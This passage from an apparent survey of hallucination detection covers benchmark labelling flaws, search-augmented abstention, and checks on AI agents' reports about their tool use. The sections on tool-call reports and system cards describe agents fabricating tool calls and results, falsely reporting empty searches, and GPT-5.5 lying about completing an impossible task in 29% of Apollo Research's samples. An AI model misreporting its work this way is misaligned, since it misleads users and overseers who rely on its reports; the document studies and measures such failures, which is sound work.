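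Word-overlap labels penalise long answers, as the Mill Lane example shows, so a detector can score well just by flagging long answers, whether or not they are false. Janiak and colleagues found that simple statistics of answer length rivalled or beat semantic entropy. Ansari and Agrahari removed this clue by matching the two groups of answers by word count. Length is partly a real sign of error, because a longer answer has more claims that could be wrong. But labels also become less reliable as answers get longer. The three best judges in Valjakka's audit disagreed with the human labels on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, and on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more.

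**Planted errors.** The questions in HaluEval come with wrong answers that GPT-3.5 wrote on request. Chen and colleagues, who built the human-labelled set TRIVIA+ from errors that models made unprompted, trained a 7-billion-parameter detector separately for each benchmark that had enough data:

| F1 | HaluEval | RAGTruth questions | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained detector | 0.996 | 0.671 | 0.663 |
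| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.694 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.869 | 0.346 | 0.675 |
| Flagging every answer | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.52 |

Answers that a model invents on request have a recognisable style, which a detector can learn without checking the answers against the passage. Natural errors look much more like correct answers. That explains why training gave detectors such a large advantage over the judge on HaluEval and none on TRIVIA+.

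The last row of the table differs between columns because the datasets have different shares of hallucinated answers: half in HaluEval, about 35% in TRIVIA+ and, judging by the published precision and recall, 18% in the RAGTruth test set. SelfCheckGPT's score of 0.346 on RAGTruth is barely better than the score from flagging every answer. The trained detector caught 70% of the hallucinated RAGTruth answers and wrongly flagged about 9% of the others. At those rates, its F1 would be 0.78 if half the answers were hallucinated and 0.42 if 5% were.

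Labels from a judge model also distort results by favouring detectors that resemble the judge. Chen and colleagues had a model label TRIVIA+, with about 75% accuracy. A detector that used the same kind of prompt plus three examples had an F1 of 0.929 on those labels but 0.692 on the human ones. The trained detector's F1 fell only from 0.708 to 0.663.

### Which earlier figures hold up

Joren and colleagues' sufficiency prompt reached 93% accuracy on 115 contexts. The two labels were almost equally common, so kappa is about 0.86 and label imbalance does not explain the accuracy. The remaining doubts are about the small sample and the harder cases in later tests. The 88% agreement between the AbstentionBench judge and people is harder to interpret because it depends on how often the models abstained in the sample.

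The 91.8% agreement between RAGTruth's labellers corresponds to a kappa of about 0.83 if each marked about 43% of the answers as hallucinated. But relabelling found far more hallucinated passages. Either the relabellers applied a stricter standard, or the original labellers tended to miss the same errors, which would not lower their agreement. Scores on the original labels, including those for ReDeEP, LettuceDetect and the probes in *Grounding Probes*, therefore mostly measure how well a detector finds the errors that the original labellers noticed.

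GPT-4 labelled the short answers behind semantic entropy's AUROC of 0.790 by comparing their meaning with the answer key, so the score does not depend on word overlap. Janiak's judge-labelled averages of 0.712 and 0.760 are not far below it. The 0.790 result still covers only errors made when models answer from memory.

The figures that most need a caveat are perplexity's 0.81–0.91, SURE-RAG's 0.895 and GPT-4o's 91.3 on the edited medical answers, which all come from tests with planted or constructed errors. Comparisons within such tests are more trustworthy than the absolute figures, because the errors stay the same while the evidence changes. GPT-4o's drop when it had no passage is real, even if 91.3 is too high for natural errors.

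## Studies of search products and agents in use

In most of the tests so far, researchers chose the passages. A search product finds its own passages, and an agent (a model that works through tools such as a search engine or an email account) adds to its context with every step. How well a test of these systems predicts everyday use depends largely on who chose the questions and who judged the answers.

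For *Hallucination-Free?*, a 2024 study of legal research tools, Stanford researchers chose the questions themselves and graded the answers by hand. Tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters retrieved real legal documents but still hallucinated on roughly 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4 without retrieval. The share of answers with invented law was probably lower, because the count also includes true statements with the wrong citation. Some questions contained false premises, which makes the set harder than a lawyer's ordinary work.

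### Conversations with and without search

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, reused questions from the Stanford study to test newer general-purpose models. Their benchmark has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and coding. GPT-5-mini wrote the research and medical questions from real papers and guidelines, and experts reviewed the whole set. Outside coding, the test has four steps:

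1. The model answers an opening question, with an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim.
2. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, one at a time.
3. GPT-5-mini, as the judge, takes up to five claims from each answer, searches for the cited source and reads its text, including PDFs.
4. A claim counts as hallucinated if the reference is wrong or the source doesn't support the claim.

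Coding answers rarely cite sources, so there the judge marks a whole answer as hallucinated if it contains an invented package, import or function call. The table shows the two models that the researchers tested both ways, which date from late 2025:

| Hallucination rate, without → with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% → 33.0% | 33.5% → 35.6% |
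| Research questions | 84.0% → 29.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% → 29.2% | 74.0% → 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% → 29.0% | 32.2% → 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% → 30.2% | 53.8% → 38.2% |

Search lowered the average rate for both models. It raised the rate for Opus on coding and for GPT-5.2 on legal cases, but each coding figure is based on at most 600 answers and each legal figure on at most 1,500 claims, and both increases are small enough to be due to chance.

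GPT-5.2's 35.6% on legal cases isn't directly comparable to the similar figure for the worst product in the 2024 study, because *HalluHard* counts hallucinated claims and the earlier study counted hallucinated answers. If an answer has five claims and each has an independent 35% chance of being hallucinated, the chance that at least one is hallucinated is 88%.

Search eliminated most of the wrong references. On the research questions, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a wrong reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share with content that the source didn't support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Opus's share of claims with unsupported content fell further, from 83.9% to 29.5%. One model cited a real paper on the question set SimpleQA as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", although SimpleQA's questions must have answers that don't change over time. A reader who checked only that the paper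 exists would miss this error.

Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. A model then has only partial evidence, perhaps a title and an abstract, and guesses the rest. The judge can open the PDF, and it compares each claim with the source rather than with what the model had read. A correct guess therefore passes, so the benchmark may undercount claims that were unsupported when the model wrote them. It can also overcount them, because the judge receives only about 1,500 words of the most relevant text and may miss a supporting passage.

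Two postgraduate students checked the judge on about 120 claims from ten research answers. Its verdicts matched their consensus on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content, while the students agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5%, respectively. The check was small and covered one of the four subjects, and most of the failures are in content, where the judge matched the consensus less often.

Hallucination rates rose in later turns on the tasks that required citations. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer appeared again later in the same conversation. A check against the later context could miss these errors, as it could in systems that search several times. On coding tasks, hallucination rates fell in later turns, probably because the follow-up questions narrowed the task, for example to one function.

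The researchers also gave models 350 short questions, some about obscure but real artworks and papers and some about invented ones. Models abstained more on the invented items. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure item leaves enough traces in the training data to make a guess worthwhile, while an invented one leaves none. *CLADE* similarly found that models abstained less when a page in the context came close to the answer.

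### Searching for answers that don't exist

Search lets a model answer more questions, including some it should decline. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects with 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some ask about the unknown ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), some have a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), and some are unclear ("What is the capital of Georgia?", where Georgia could be the country or the US state). The researchers picked the unanswerable questions by hand from existing datasets and matched them with answerable ones of similar length and meaning. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers and agreed with human labels 84% of the time. As in AbstentionBench, a caveat can count as abstaining.

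Nine models from 2024 and 2025 answered with and without a tool that searched Wikipedia up to ten times. Search raised their average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% and lowered abstention on unanswerable ones from about 54% to 47.7%. (The paper describes these as changes of 24.0% and 12.8%, which are relative to the starting values.)

One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for more than half of the fall in abstention. It abstained on over 60% of the unanswerable questions without search and on 27.5% with it. The average for the other eight models was already poor without search, at 52.7%, and fell only to 50.2% with it. One of those eight abstained slightly more with search. In both conditions, models abstained least on unclear questions, averaging 27.7% without search and 22.0% with it.

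Longer searches did more harm. When the researchers raised o4-mini's search limit from zero to 19, its accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving at about seven searches, while it abstained less and less often on unanswerable ones. Thakur and colleagues found a similar pattern on Minecraft questions. For most models, the most costly failures came on unanswerable questions that the model searched for repeatedly and then answered anyway. A long search may therefore be a useful warning sign, as it was for GPT-5-mini in Kale's test.

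How often the models abstained depended heavily on the documents the search returned. Xie and colleagues had a judge model sort these documents into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated there was none, for instance by describing the matter as uncertain. The six models tested abstained on 16% to 20% of unanswerable questions when all the documents seemed to support an answer, and on 89% to 99% when all indicated there was none. Part of this gap may come from the questions themselves, because a search on a plainly unanswerable question is more likely to return documents that discuss the uncertainty. But the gap fits Setiawan's results with misleading passages.

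Only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions indicate that there is no answer. People rarely write pages to explain, for example, that tigers don't lay eggs. When the researchers added ten such documents per question to the collection, average abstention rose by only 3.6 percentage points, perhaps because the search ranked the documents too low.

Changing the prompt worked better:

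| Average over six models | Answerable questions correct | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Search with the ordinary prompt | 71.4% | 50.2% |
| Told that abstaining is acceptable | 69.9% | 60.2% |
| Judges first whether the question has an answer | 69.9% | 61.5% |
| Given examples of proper abstention | 69.6% | 63.4% |

Even with the best prompt, more than a third of the unanswerable questions still got an answer. Such instructions worked far better in Setiawan's test with missing evidence, where the models only had to notice that the passages lacked an answer. A model asked for the capital of Georgia may find a page about either the state or the country and not notice that the question could mean the other.

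### Reports of tool calls that don't match the log

An agent consists of a model and a runtime, the ordinary program that operates the tools. The model writes a request in a set format, the runtime carries it out, and the result goes into the model's context. The model then writes its report one token at a time, like any other text, and nothing in this process forces the report to match what the runtime did. Suppose a user asks an agent to check for emails from Alice, and there are three:

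- The agent may reply that it checked the inbox when it never sent a request. It may even write out an imitation of the request and its result.
- It may run the search and report five emails. The number in its reply is a prediction, since the model has no step that counts the results unless it uses a tool for that.
- It may run the search, receive three emails and report that there are none.

To the user, the last error looks exactly like a proper abstention. The first leaves only a missing entry in the log, with no wrong result to compare with the reply. But the log is enough to identify all three errors, and it needs little interpretation, unlike a retrieved passage.

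Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, turns this into an automatic check:

1. The runtime runs the tool and stores a receipt with the tool's name, the time, the number of results and key facts such as senders or prices. It signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees, so the model can't forge one.
2. The model receives the tool's output and the receipt's ID. It writes its reply and labels where each claim comes from, such as direct tool output, an inference, an outside source or an empty result.
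3. A program compares the claims with the receipts. A call without a receipt never happened, a count must equal the recorded count, and "nothing found" passes only if the recorded count is zero.
4. The user sees the reply with a trust level attached.

The comparison takes less than 15 milliseconds and no further calls to a model. (In the formula printed in the paper, the signature doesn't directly cover the result count or the key facts, so anyone who reuses it should add them.)

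Basu tested the method on 1,800 invented scenarios in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish, of which 1,200 contained a planted error. The table compares it with a classifier trained on features of the reply and with self-consistency, which flags claims that change when the model answers again:

| Planted error | Receipts | Trained classifier | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call that never happened | 94.2% | 65% | 38% |
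| "Nothing found" when the tool returned results | 91.3% | 60% | 35% |
| Wrong fact | 89.1% | 68% | 41% |
| Wrong count | 87.6% | 71% | 52% |
| Inference presented as tool output | 82.3% | 72% | 55% |
| Source the agent never opened | 78.4% | 58% | 48% |
| False alarms on correct replies | 4% | 10% | 12% |

These figures overstate how well the receipts work. Basu built both the system and the benchmark, and most of the planted errors contradict the fields that a receipt records. A fabricated call, for example, is a reference to a call ID that doesn't exist, which a simple lookup should always catch. The comparison with self-consistency is also weak, because the model answered only twice, whereas the methods described earlier draw ten or twenty samples. The paper reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six kinds of error are equally common and their detection rates average 87%. With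 87% detection and a 4% false alarm rate, about half of the flags would be correct in a product where 5% of replies contain an error.

Still, there is good reason to expect an advantage on the errors in the table's first two rows. A model that invents a tool call may repeat it when asked again, but the log will have no entry for it.

The log can't show whether the tool call was sensible. If the agent misspells Alice's name, the search returns nothing, and the reply "There are no emails from Alice" passes the check with a genuine receipt, even though the evidence shows only that a search for the misspelled name found nothing. A receipt also can't reveal that a tool returned wrong data. Distinguishing inferences from observations depends partly on the model labelling its own claims truthfully, and the models followed the labelling instruction about 85% to 92% of the time.

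Evidence from real work is harder to find. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises Anthropic's account of 886 sessions in which its own staff used Claude Mythos 5. The users chose the tasks, and Anthropic judged the results. The recurring failures included presenting guesses as facts and skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort. A log check is meant to catch both. The account describes patterns and cases, so it can't replace a measured rate.

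Two tests give rates for agents' false reports about their own work. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5, lists a 4.6% rate of dishonest coding summaries for that model, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Apollo Research, an outside safety lab, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task, and the model lied about having completed it in 29% of samples, up from 7% for GPT-5.4. The tasks differ, so these figures can't be used to rank the companies, but Apollo's result shows that a newer model isn't always more truthful about its work.

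### Missing documents, tools and images

Developers publish some measurements in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The developer chooses the prompts and judges the replies. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, gives scores for two kinds of prompt directly relevant to thin evidence. The first kind calls for a tool the model doesn't have, and the second refers to material that isn't in the context. Mythos Preview replied honestly to 84.8% of the first kind and 93.8% of the second. The best earlier Claude models scored 61.8% and 80.8%.

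According to the summary, earlier models often wrote out fabricated tool calls and results, as if a database or a command line had responded, while Mythos Preview replied that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative. Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.7 were 89.5% for missing tools and 91.8% for missing material, so the two problems don't necessarily improve together. Anthropic describes hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6.

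The published figures from OpenAI and Google mostly answer a different question. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 puts the share of responses with incorrect information at up to 5.8% with web browsing and 10.9% without, which measures truth when evidence is usually available. Google has its own factuality benchmark, whose results Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports for three models from 2025:

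| Accuracy | Answering from a document | Using search | Describing an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 77.7% | 44.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 73.2% | 39.2% |

In all three columns, the model has the material or can search for it, so the scores measure how well it uses evidence, not how it behaves without any. Images were the weakest area for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, even though both models could see them.

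A missing image is the same kind of problem as a missing attachment. If a photograph fails to upload, any specific description of it is unsupported. The description may still sound plausible, because the question often reveals what the picture should show. A request to find the fracture in an X-ray, for instance, suggests that there is one. The runtime can check whether a file arrived, so a simple rule can stop the model from answering when the prompt mentions an image and there is none, without a detector having to read the reply. The rule wouldn't help with an image that arrives blank or too blurred to read.

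Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench*, a benchmark from the analyst firm AIMultiple updated in August 2026, tests several developers' models on absent information. Each test fills a model's context with long text and includes a question about a metric that the target document doesn't contain. The firm chose the 204 questions. Claude Fable 5, running as an agent, invented nothing and scored 100%. GPT-5.5 scored 98.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is about three questions, too few to separate them, but Opus 4.8 failed about 38. Fable's score may be partly due to running as an agent, since an agent can search the document again before it answers. The benchmark also tests only clear-cut cases where the figure doesn't exist, and leaves out the near misses and misleading passages that caused the most trouble in the controlled experiments.
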